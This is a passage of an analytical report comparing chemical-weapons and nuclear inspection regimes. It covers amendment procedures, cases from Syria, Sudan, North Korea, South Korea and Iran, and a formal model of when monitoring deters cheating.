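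China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia tried to narrow challenge inspections by reinterpreting the text. They argued that a state should have to exhaust every form of consultation before requesting an inspection. Article IX encourages consultation but preserves the right to request an inspection at any time. If the six governments' reading had prevailed, a suspect government could have gained weeks of warning without any amendment to the treaty.

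Lack of money also limited inspections. In February 2001 the OPCW's Director-General warned that unpaid contributions might force him to cut industry inspections from 140 a year to 25. About two-thirds of the parties were behind with their regular payments.

### Missing visas, entry points and radio frequencies

An inspection team that must leave for another country within hours needs visas, flight clearances and other standing arrangements in place beforehand. Part II of the Verification Annex requires every party to make these arrangements. The table shows the position on 31 May 2025, as reported in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), which the Director-General sent to the Executive Council that July. The figure of 99 is the total of 193 parties minus those in the other groups.

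| Arrangement | Parties that had made it | Parties with a partial arrangement | Parties with nothing adequate on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas for inspectors | 144, including those that had promised them or required no visa | 29, with visas for a year or less | 20 |
| Named points of entry | 142 | None | 51 |
| Clearance for non-scheduled aircraft | 51, permanently | 43, renewed yearly or with advice on faster approval | 99 |
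| Radio frequencies | 86, including those that had set conditions or explained how to get them quickly | None | 107 |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. A team without an agreed radio frequency would be slower and less secure, but it could still work. The lack of a visa or a designated point of entry could stop it from arriving. The deadlines for access start only when the team reaches the point of entry, so a host that has never designated one can clear the building to be inspected while arguing about where the aircraft should land.

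The OPCW's update does not name the countries concerned, and neglect may explain most of the gaps. Many small states have little chemical industry and no reason to expect inspectors at short notice. Still, the number of missing entry points is striking 28 years after the rules took effect. Governments have had no challenge inspections to host, so they have had few occasions to notice the gaps. The OPCW has suggested that states could waive visas for inspectors who carry United Nations travel documents.

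The OPCW has also had trouble keeping experienced staff, because inspectors could normally serve for no more than seven years. In November 2024 the parties allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors, and the agency reports a noticeable improvement. Thirteen inspectors also trained with live chemical agents in Slovakia in May 2025, practising challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use.

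### How the chemical rules can change

Amending the convention itself is difficult. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, at least a third of the parties, now 65, must first support holding an amendment conference. The amendment then needs votes in favour from a majority of all parties, now 97, and a single vote against defeats it. Every state that voted in favour must also ratify it. Thirty days after the last of those ratifications, the amendment binds all parties, including any that abstained or stayed away. Under the NPT, such a party could remain under the old rules.

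The convention has a quicker procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, and for all changes to the lists of chemicals. The Director-General has 60 days to assess a proposal, and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, it counts as approved. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those voting if it cannot reach consensus. The change normally binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval. Without an objection, the process can take a little over a year.

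The drafters barred this procedure for the challenge inspection rules in Part X of the Verification Annex, so states cannot use a two-thirds vote to lengthen the host's deadlines or weaken the access rules. But this also makes the rules hard to improve. If experience showed that 108 hours was too long to wait for access, one objecting government could keep the limit in place.

### The chemicals added in 2019

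The parties first used the quick procedure to add chemicals to the schedules after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury, England. The OPCW confirmed that the substance used was a toxic chemical not on any schedule. It belonged to the Novichok group of nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose. But routine declarations and inspections depend largely on the convention's schedules. Tucker had explained about a decade earlier that nobody had listed the Novichoks because Russia would not acknowledge developing them and several Western governments feared that publishing their structures would help others make them.

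On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. The Executive Council recommended the change on 14 January 2019, but one party objected within the 90-day objection period. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the objection but does not name the party. According to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*, Russia initially opposed the proposal and relented after making one of its own.

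Russia had submitted its rival list on 29 November 2018. That proposal also met an objection, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The four governments held talks with the OPCW's staff, and Russia submitted a revised version on 24 September 2019. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November. According to CBW Events, the formal proceedings took only a few seconds because no delegation wanted to speak, and spontaneous applause followed.

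The additions took effect for all parties on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). That was almost twenty months after the first proposal, and the objections caused part of the delay. Governments did not have to ratify the additions and could not opt out of them. According to Chemistry World, these were the first additions since the treaty took effect in 1997. The obstacle had been political, since the procedure had been available throughout those 22 years.

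### The vote of June 2018

The Conference can also give the OPCW new work without changing the treaty. At a special session in June 2018, it decided that the agency should identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Until then, the OPCW's own investigators had established only whether an attack had taken place. A joint investigation with the United Nations had assigned blame, but it ended in 2017. The decision also allows the OPCW to help any party, on request, identify who carried out an attack on its territory.

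The governments could not agree, so they voted on 27 June. The decision passed by 82 votes to 24, with 71 needed for a two-thirds majority of those voting. Fewer than half of the parties voted for it, because many abstained or were absent. Russia voted against, arguing that assigning blame went beyond the convention and belonged to the UN Security Council. If the majority had treated the change as an amendment, Russia's vote alone would have blocked it.

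The decision widened what the OPCW could conclude but gave inspectors no new right to enter a site. A state that rejected the decision could still refuse to cooperate with the new investigators, who would then have to rely on evidence from elsewhere. The vote also did political damage, according to CBW Events. When the parties met in November 2018 to review the convention, they could not agree on a final report, mainly because of their dispute over attribution.

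### How the nuclear rules change

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members and decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, although it usually seeks consensus. It can therefore act faster than a conference of all parties to a treaty, but only within the limits of the agreement each state has signed.

Changes to the technical arrangements attached to an agreement also need the state's acceptance. In 2003 Iran agreed to report new nuclear plants earlier than it had been required to, but in 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old deadlines. The IAEA replied that a state could not drop the new deadlines on its own. While the two sides disagreed, the IAEA did not receive the early notice it wanted.

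The Additional Protocol's lists of manufacturing activities and export equipment are easier to update. Article 16 of the model lets the Board amend them, but only after taking advice from a working group open to all members. An amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it, and no state has to ratify it. A state with a protocol in force has therefore agreed in advance to be bound by future lists, though not by changes to the inspectors' rights of access.

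A 2005 reform was harder to carry out because it concerned agreements already in force. Since the 1970s the IAEA had offered states with little or no nuclear material a small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the detailed rules in their safeguards agreements. A state with such a protocol did not have to send an initial inventory of its material, and the IAEA had no routine right to inspect. The agency therefore had to rely largely on the state's word that it qualified.

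In September 2005 the Board changed the standard text. States with the new version must provide an initial inventory, report plans for a nuclear facility early and let the IAEA inspect. A state that has a facility, or has decided to build one, no longer qualifies. The Board also decided to approve only the new version from then on.

The reform applied at once to every state that signed a new protocol, but to change an existing one the IAEA had to exchange letters with the government, which could decline. About thirty states still had the old version fifteen years later. Most had very little nuclear activity, but they included some of the states that most needed the reform. Saudi Arabia, for example, was building a research reactor and did not formally ask to give up its protocol until 2024.

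### The dispute over the state-level concept

The IAEA has also changed how it uses its existing rights. Its inspectors once planned most of their work facility by facility, using criteria based on the type and quantity of nuclear material. Under the state-level concept, developed in the 2000s, they consider the country as a whole. Analysts identify plausible ways the state could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting spent fuel or building a secret enrichment plant, and then decide which inspections and other checks would best detect each one. Two countries with identical reactors may therefore receive different numbers of visits.

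Supporters say this makes sensible use of limited staff, since visiting a well-understood reactor may add less assurance than investigating an unexplained purchase. Russia led the objections, which became prominent at the IAEA's General Conference in 2012. It argued that the secretariat was changing the safeguards system without a clear mandate from governments, and that judgements about a whole country could be subjective or rely on intelligence from hostile states. Several other countries shared some of these concerns.

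Yukiya Amano, then Director General, answered with a report in August 2013 and a longer one a year later. He assured governments that the concept created no new rights for the IAEA or obligations for states, and that inspectors would stay within each state's existing agreement. In September 2014 the Board took note of the second report, which allowed the work to continue without formal endorsement.

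Amano's assurance answers the legal objection better than the political one. A state cannot refuse an inspection that its agreement permits merely because the IAEA chose it by a new method. But the concept gives officials more discretion over which states receive those inspections, and a government that distrusts the officials has little way of checking how they used that discretion.

### Speed, votes and unwilling states

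The table compares these routes. It includes national laws because a single legislature can narrow inspection rights in practice even though it cannot change the treaty.

| Route | Speed | Approval needed | Is an unwilling state bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC amendment | No fixed limit | A majority of all parties with no votes against, then ratification by every yes voter | Yes, unless it blocks the amendment by voting no |
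| CWC technical change | About a year; almost twenty months for the 2019 additions | No party objects, or two-thirds of those voting | Yes |
| CWC Conference decision | Days, once the Conference meets | Consensus, or two-thirds of those voting | The OPCW must carry it out, but the state may not cooperate |
| IAEA Board decision | Can be immediate | A majority of Board members voting | Only as far as its existing agreement allows |
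| New technical lists for the Additional Protocol | Four months after adoption | A majority of Board members voting | Yes, if it has a protocol in force |
| New small quantities protocol | Years for existing holders | The Board and the state concerned | No, if it already has the old version |
| State-level concept | Gradual | No formal vote; the Board took note | Yes, within its existing agreement |
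| National law | As fast as the legislature acts | That country's legislature | Other parties cannot veto it |

The CWC is better at binding a reluctant state to new technical rules, because states that join it accept its procedure for changing its lists. The nuclear regime has a nominally faster procedure for changing the Additional Protocol's lists, but it applies only to states that chose to accept a protocol. Neither regime can easily impose wider physical access. One government can veto a change to challenge inspections under the CWC, while each government can decline new access for itself under the nuclear system.

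A state can reduce inspectors' access without using any of these procedures. The US Congress and India's Parliament wrote their exemptions without asking the other parties, and 51 governments left inspectors without a designated entry point by not sending the OPCW the information.

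## What happened when the inspection rights were tested

Most inspections under both treaties go ahead without a dispute. In a normal year, the OPCW visits more than two hundred commercial chemical plants and the IAEA carries out around two thousand inspections of declared nuclear facilities. The rights meant for cases of suspected cheating have been used much less often.

| Right | Use up to November 2026 |
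|---|---|
| CWC challenge inspection | No known request |
| CWC investigation of alleged use | No known request |
| IAEA special inspection | One at Romania's own request in 1992; one that North Korea refused in 1993 |
| Complementary access under the Additional Protocol | Dozens of visits a year, most of them uncontested |

### Why no government has asked for a challenge inspection

In July 2025 the OPCW reported that no party had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use since the convention took effect in 1997. No party appears to have made either request by the end of November 2026, although the United States was by then openly accusing Sudan of using chemical weapons.

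The usual explanation is that requesting an inspection is politically risky. The request is an open accusation, and the accused government can retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own sites.

A request could also fail if inspectors, arriving after as much as five days' warning, found no evidence of a violation. The host would then present their report as proof of innocence, and the accuser would have revealed its intelligence without gaining anything. American and British claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war proved wrong, which has probably made governments more cautious about risking their credibility on an inspection.

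A powerful ally can also protect a suspect. It could not block the inspection alone, because that takes 31 votes on the Executive Council. Its protection would matter more if inspectors found evidence of a violation and the case went to the UN Security Council. Russia, for example, used its veto there in November 2017 to stop the Security Council from extending the joint investigation that had blamed Syria for a sarin attack. A government that expects a veto has less reason to request an inspection.

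The OPCW's own, more practical explanation is that the challenge inspection is a product of a different political environment, and that governments have asked for ad hoc missions instead, in countries including Germany, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. These missions are easier to arrange because the country that wants help invites the inspectors. Three visits to Ukraine confirmed CS, a riot control agent, in samples from the battlefield, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). But an invited team can work only where its host has control, so it may identify a poison without reaching the place that produced it.

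Supporters of the challenge inspection reply that it can deter violations without ever being used. A government that wants a secret nerve agent plant has to assume that inspectors could arrive within days, so it must keep the plant small and tell few people. Some governments may have given up the idea for this reason, though nobody could know how many. But deterrence also requires governments to believe that someone would request an inspection, and that belief weakens each time a government has good grounds to request one and doesn't. Syria gave other governments such grounds repeatedly between 2013 and 2024.

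### Syria's incomplete chemical declaration

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships took them out of the country in 2014, and other states oversaw their destruction. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

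An Executive Council decision of 27 September 2013 gave inspectors in Syria a right beyond the convention's routine rules. They could visit any undeclared site that another party linked to the programme, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted. The Security Council demanded unfettered access on the same day. The right to visit these sites partly explains why nobody requested a challenge inspection, since other governments already had a less confrontational way to send inspectors to a suspect site.

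The right to inspect was difficult to use during Syria's civil war. Inspectors relied on the Syrian government for security and documents, and someone had to know which sites to name. From 2014 a team of OPCW staff concentrated on Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. The team identified 26 gaps and inconsistencies, some involving large quantities of warfare agents, and by May 2026 the OPCW had resolved only seven.

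Chemical attacks continued in the meantime. The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether attacks had taken place and, after the 2018 vote, another team to identify the attackers. This team's fifth report, in January 2026, concerned an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita more than nine years earlier, in October 2016. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of Syrian government forces had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder, and that 35 people were injured.

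The attack on Douma in April 2018, which led Greengarden to consider a challenge inspection, shows how much inspections depended on local conditions. Investigators reached the site two weeks later. Challenge inspections have shorter deadlines, but Syrian and Russian forces controlled the town, and a stricter deadline would not have made the roads safe or the hosts more cooperative.

The parties then tried penalties. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017. Syria did neither, so in April 2021 the parties suspended some of its rights in the organisation, including its vote. The Syrian government still did not complete the declaration.

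Access improved after Syria's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 locations were involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. Between March 2025 and May 2026, inspectors visited more than 20 locations and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. In May 2026, a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

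These finds show that inspectors were right to doubt the declaration. The old government kept prohibited weapons for more than a decade, and the threat of a challenge inspection did not persuade it to give them up. A single request might not have exposed them, because a challenge inspection goes to one site and the accuser would have needed to pick the right one out of more than a hundred. Even with a cooperative government, the OPCW would need more than four years to visit the remaining locations at its pace since March 2025.

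Evidence can also disappear under a cooperative government. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security problems and missing information delayed its inspectors' visit until 27 January 2026, when officials said the cylinders were no longer there. The next day the authorities said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The OPCW had asked Syria to keep them in place. Syria opened an investigation. Inspectors could examine only some possible remains at the scrapyard.

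### Written questions to Sudan and Russia

Article IX also offers a milder procedure than a challenge inspection. A party can ask another to clear up a suspicion, directly or through the Executive Council, and the accused has ten days to reply. The request does not give anyone the right to visit a site. Governments used this procedure in the two most prominent disputes of 2025 and 2026.

The United States determined in April 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons the year before, in its war against the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. Sudan denied it. Some parties asked Sudan for clarification, but in March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General said he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for anything more. He added that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. The ad hoc inspections the negotiators rejected might have given them that authority.

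The National reports that in July 2026 the United States called for inspectors to have immediate and unrestricted access in Sudan, and rejected a national inquiry as a substitute. The United States also confirmed a second round of sanctions. But it relied on Sudan to agree to the access, although a challenge inspection would not have needed Sudan's consent. The reluctance to share intelligence may be part of the reason. Sabrina Dallafior, who had since become the OPCW's Director-General, told the parties in November that nobody had given her staff detailed information about the allegations, and invited governments to share evidence confidentially (The National). Fighting in the country would also have made an inspection dangerous.

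Public evidence suggests, but does not establish, that Sudan's army used chemical weapons. In September, former OPCW officials published a report based on interviews with eight Sudanese witnesses. They found the accounts of exposure to toxic chemicals credible but could not conclude that the army had used chemical weapons, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Newspaper investigations the same month went further and described a secret weapons programme. The Sudanese state news agency SUNA says in *Aucune preuve documentée à l'appui des accusations contre le pays* (2026) that Sudan offered to receive experts for a field investigation and that the United States did not respond. SUNA speaks for the accused government, but a challenge inspection would have tested the offer.

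Sudan then lost its seat on the Executive Council. The United States had threatened that seat in March (allAfrica, *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations*, 2026). Rwanda's term ended without renewal at the same time, so ordinary rotation among African states may also have contributed.

The dispute with Russia seems to concern the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024. On 14 February 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. On 5 March the five governments asked the Executive Council to obtain clarification from Russia. Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten days allowed, and France sent a further letter on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

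A challenge inspection would have suited this case poorly. A request for one has to name a location, and a laboratory can make enough poison to kill one person without leaving much for inspectors to find two years later. The lack of a challenge inspection is therefore weaker evidence of political timidity here than in Syria or Sudan.

### North Korea refuses a special inspection

The nuclear agency's equivalent right had its only serious test in 1993. North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. But samples that IAEA inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear site suggested several operations over a longer period, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it declared.

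American satellite images showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold nuclear waste. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had produced. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme.

The IAEA's Board followed the procedure in the safeguards agreement. On 25 February it called on North Korea to admit inspectors without delay. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, the first party to do so. On 1 April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which in May asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

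The special inspection never took place. Under a deal with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The deal postponed the question of North Korea's past production for years. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, again announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

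The existing rights partly worked. Ordinary inspections exposed a false declaration within months, and the refusal alerted other governments to a serious problem. The freeze, which probably would not have happened without the crisis, held back plutonium production for eight years. But the Board's demand did not get inspectors into the two buildings, and the only body that could have enforced the demand was unwilling to. The IAEA has not formally sought a special inspection since.

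### What South Korea disclosed in 2004

South Korea brought its Additional Protocol into force in February 2004, and its wider declaration was due within 180 days. In August the government told the IAEA that South Korean scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. The government should have reported this at the time.

IAEA inspectors visited the laboratories and took samples. They established that the laser experiments had produced about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium, and that enrichment had reached 77 per cent in one experiment. South Korean scientists had also separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s and had made uranium metal without declaring it. These quantities were far too small for a weapon, but the methods were relevant to making one.

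Before the protocol took effect, the IAEA had asked to visit the laser laboratories, and South Korea had declined. Under the protocol, the government had to describe its nuclear research in a detailed declaration. Leaving out the experiments would have made the declaration false, and inspectors had new powers to investigate it. The protocol thus produced information before inspectors had to force access to any site.

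In November 2004 the Board called the failure to report a matter of serious concern, but it did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council. It took into account the small quantities and South Korea's cooperation. Critics complained that the Board had treated an American ally leniently while Iran faced referral. In 2008 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in South Korea was in peaceful use. The case is good evidence that a wider declaration can reveal past violations, but a government with an active weapons programme would have had a stronger motive to lie.

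### Syria's destroyed reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert, at a site known as al-Kibar or Dair Alzour. In April 2008 American officials said that it had been a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. Syria called the building a non-nuclear military facility and cleared away the ruins.

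Syria agreed to one visit to the site, in June 2008. Inspectors found uranium particles that did not match any material Syria had declared. Syria then refused further visits and did not let inspectors into three other places that the IAEA suspected were connected with the site.

Several former officials and outside experts urged the IAEA to request a special inspection in Syria. Neither Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, nor his successor Yukiya Amano did so. They had reasons to hesitate. A refusal would have put the agency's authority in question again, as North Korea's had, and Syria had already had time to remove evidence. Amano instead told the Board in May 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in June and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

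After the change of government, Syria told the IAEA about a secret site in a letter of 17 July 2026. Inspectors led by Director General Rafael Grossi found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, including 55 tonnes in finished fuel rods, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria*. That is roughly one load of fuel for a Yongbyon-type reactor. The IAEA put all the material under seals and surveillance.

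Inspectors also returned to al-Kibar in August and confirmed that its cooling infrastructure was consistent with a reactor (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). The IAEA judged that Syria had configured the plant to produce material for possible use in nuclear weapons (ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The IAEA then closed its investigation.

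Syria had therefore kept tonnes of reactor fuel outside safeguards for nearly nineteen years after the bombing. A special inspection at al-Kibar would probably have settled the reactor question sooner, but it might not have found the fuel. Inspectors would have needed to know about the second site or find records that led them to it. Because the IAEA feared another refusal, it lost its best chance of getting those records while they were recent.

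### Iran's voluntary access and its withdrawal

Iran has tested more of the IAEA's rights than any other country. Its safeguards agreement dates from 1974. In August 2002 an exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and the IAEA began asking what else Iran had not declared. Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, then agreed in August 2003 after renovating the building. Inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. This showed how hard it is to clean a site thoroughly, but also that a host without an Additional Protocol in force could delay sampling long enough to renovate.

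Iran signed a protocol on 18 December 2003 and applied it voluntarily without ratifying it. Iran stopped applying it in February 2006, the month the Board voted to report the country to the Security Council. It could stop without leaving any treaty because it had never brought the protocol into force.

After several rounds of UN sanctions, Iran agreed with six major powers in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme, and from January 2016 it again applied the protocol voluntarily. In February 2019 inspectors used complementary access to take samples at a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. Israel had publicly identified the warehouse months earlier, and satellite images suggested that Iran had since cleared it, but the samples contained uranium particles.

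In January 2020 the IAEA asked for access to two other locations, and Iran refused. The Board called on Iran to comply in June, Grossi reached an agreement in Tehran in August, and inspectors visited both places over the following weeks. They found uranium particles at each, and Iran never explained all of them in a way the IAEA considered credible. The protocol requires only 24 hours' notice, but the first visit took about seven months to arrange. The result was still better than in North Korea, because the Board's pressure and the technical evidence eventually got inspectors inside.

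The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the agreement's limits. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol for the second time. Since then it has provided no updated declarations under the protocol, and inspectors have had no complementary access anywhere in the country, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so the IAEA no longer knows how many Iran has.

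The ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, and repeated that action by Iran was "essential and urgent". The Board had now made both the demand and the finding that the model agreement provides for. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day.

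Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

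In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. By November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged, according to the IAEA (2025), but Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 halted inspections again. Inspections resumed in June, but only at the Bushehr power plant. The 2025 attacks left 13 of Iran's declared facilities undamaged, so physical damage does not explain most of the lost access.

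The most pressing question is what has happened to the enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent. If all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency treats as a significant quantity. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. Satellite images of the traffic cannot show what the vehicles carried.

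On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China can veto any new measures in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran's ambassador said Iran would cooperate only as far as circumstances and safety allowed.

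Iran's safety argument has some merit, since it has suffered two rounds of attacks on sites it had opened to inspectors. It would also have to tell the IAEA where its remaining uranium is, and may fear that the information would reach the governments that bombed it. But the same secrecy would also hide a decision to build a weapon, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart without inspections.

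In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The following week he told the Board that Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it had been unable to check Iran's stock for seventeen months. It still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material.

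## Whether the order of negotiation explains the difference

The argument for settling inspection first is that states are likely to concede more access when it is a condition of the treaty than when they are asked for it later. Before a treaty exists, a government that wants the ban has to accept the inspections that come with it, because other governments will not join otherwise. Once the treaty is in force, that government already has the ban. Others can ask it for more access, but they are unlikely to give up the ban if it refuses.

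The number of states bound by each right seems to support this claim. All 193 parties to the CWC are subject to challenge inspections, while 47 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in mid-2025. Other measures of strength support it less. Complementary access was added later, yet it is faster than a challenge inspection, and IAEA staff can start it without an accusation.

The date of a text matters less than it appears to, even for how many states accept it. Governments wrote the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements in 1970 and 1971, after the NPT had entered into force, and by June 2025 only three non-nuclear-weapon parties lacked one. Article III had committed all such parties to accept safeguards before they knew the details. It did not commit them to the Additional Protocol, and many more states have declined it. The protocol also requires more of states,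 which must account for part of the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that a text written after a treaty can bind almost every party if joining the treaty already obliges states to accept it.

### Explanations that do not depend on the order

The Gulf War and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme affected both regimes at about the same time, when the chemical treaty was still a draft and the nuclear one had been in force for two decades. This rough natural experiment favours the claim that the order of negotiation matters. The chemical negotiators finished compulsory rules about eighteen months after the war, whereas the nuclear protocol took six years and remained voluntary. But the Soviet Union had already accepted the most difficult term of the chemical treaty, challenge inspections without a right of refusal, in 1987, so the war sped up an agreement that was already being made.

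That Soviet change suggests another cause. In a 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that expected their rival to cheat may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of chemical weapons and missiles within a few months of each other. The order of negotiation does not explain why the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987 rather than 1984.

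Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the NPT also exempts five nuclear-weapon states from compulsory inspection. The American version of the Additional Protocol is meant mainly to help the IAEA develop better tools and techniques, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021), so the United States, which pushed hardest for the protocol, had little to fear from it. Non-aligned states insist that voluntary measures must not become legal safeguards obligations, according to Hiroshima for Peace. They might have objected less if the five exempt states had faced the same inspections.

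Unequal treatment probably explains some of the difference between the CWC and the NPT. It does not explain why so many more states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement than a protocol, because the same five states are exempt from both.

Negotiators also learned from earlier treaties. The CWC's negotiators studied the IAEA, and IAEA staff later borrowed ideas from the CWC. If learning were the main cause, the newest text should have the best procedures, whether or not its parent treaty was already in force. The Additional Protocol's short notice periods fit this explanation better than they fit the timing claim.

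### How much openness a state can afford

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that inspections create a dilemma at any stage. A state has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it is not cheating, but the same inspections may expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit.

In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. The watching state offers concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. This deters cheating if

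δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what a cheat stands to lose, and the right side is what it stands to gain. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period. G is the benefit of success compared with being punished, and S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. The factor δ, which is less than one, reduces the weight of future gains and losses.

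Suppose δ is 0.9, λ and k are both 0.2, G is 6 and S is 2. The right side is then 0.88, and monitoring must have at least a 36 per cent chance of exposing the attempt in each period. If satellites and spies can achieve that, the states do not need inspectors. The naval treaties between the world wars limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide.

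Where inspectors are needed, there is also an upper limit on openness, beyond which the watching state would gain more by using what it has learned, in a war or an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is below this limit. According to Coe and Vaynman, this explains why Iraq kept obstructing inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted access to presidential palaces and to the office responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

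The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the most useful of their cases for judging the timing claim, because both rounds of talks took place before there was a treaty. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either.

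In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators reduced the risk to military secrets. The United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also decided that their military was objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect its strength. Access was a condition of a treaty in both rounds, so the order of negotiation cannot explain why only the second succeeded.

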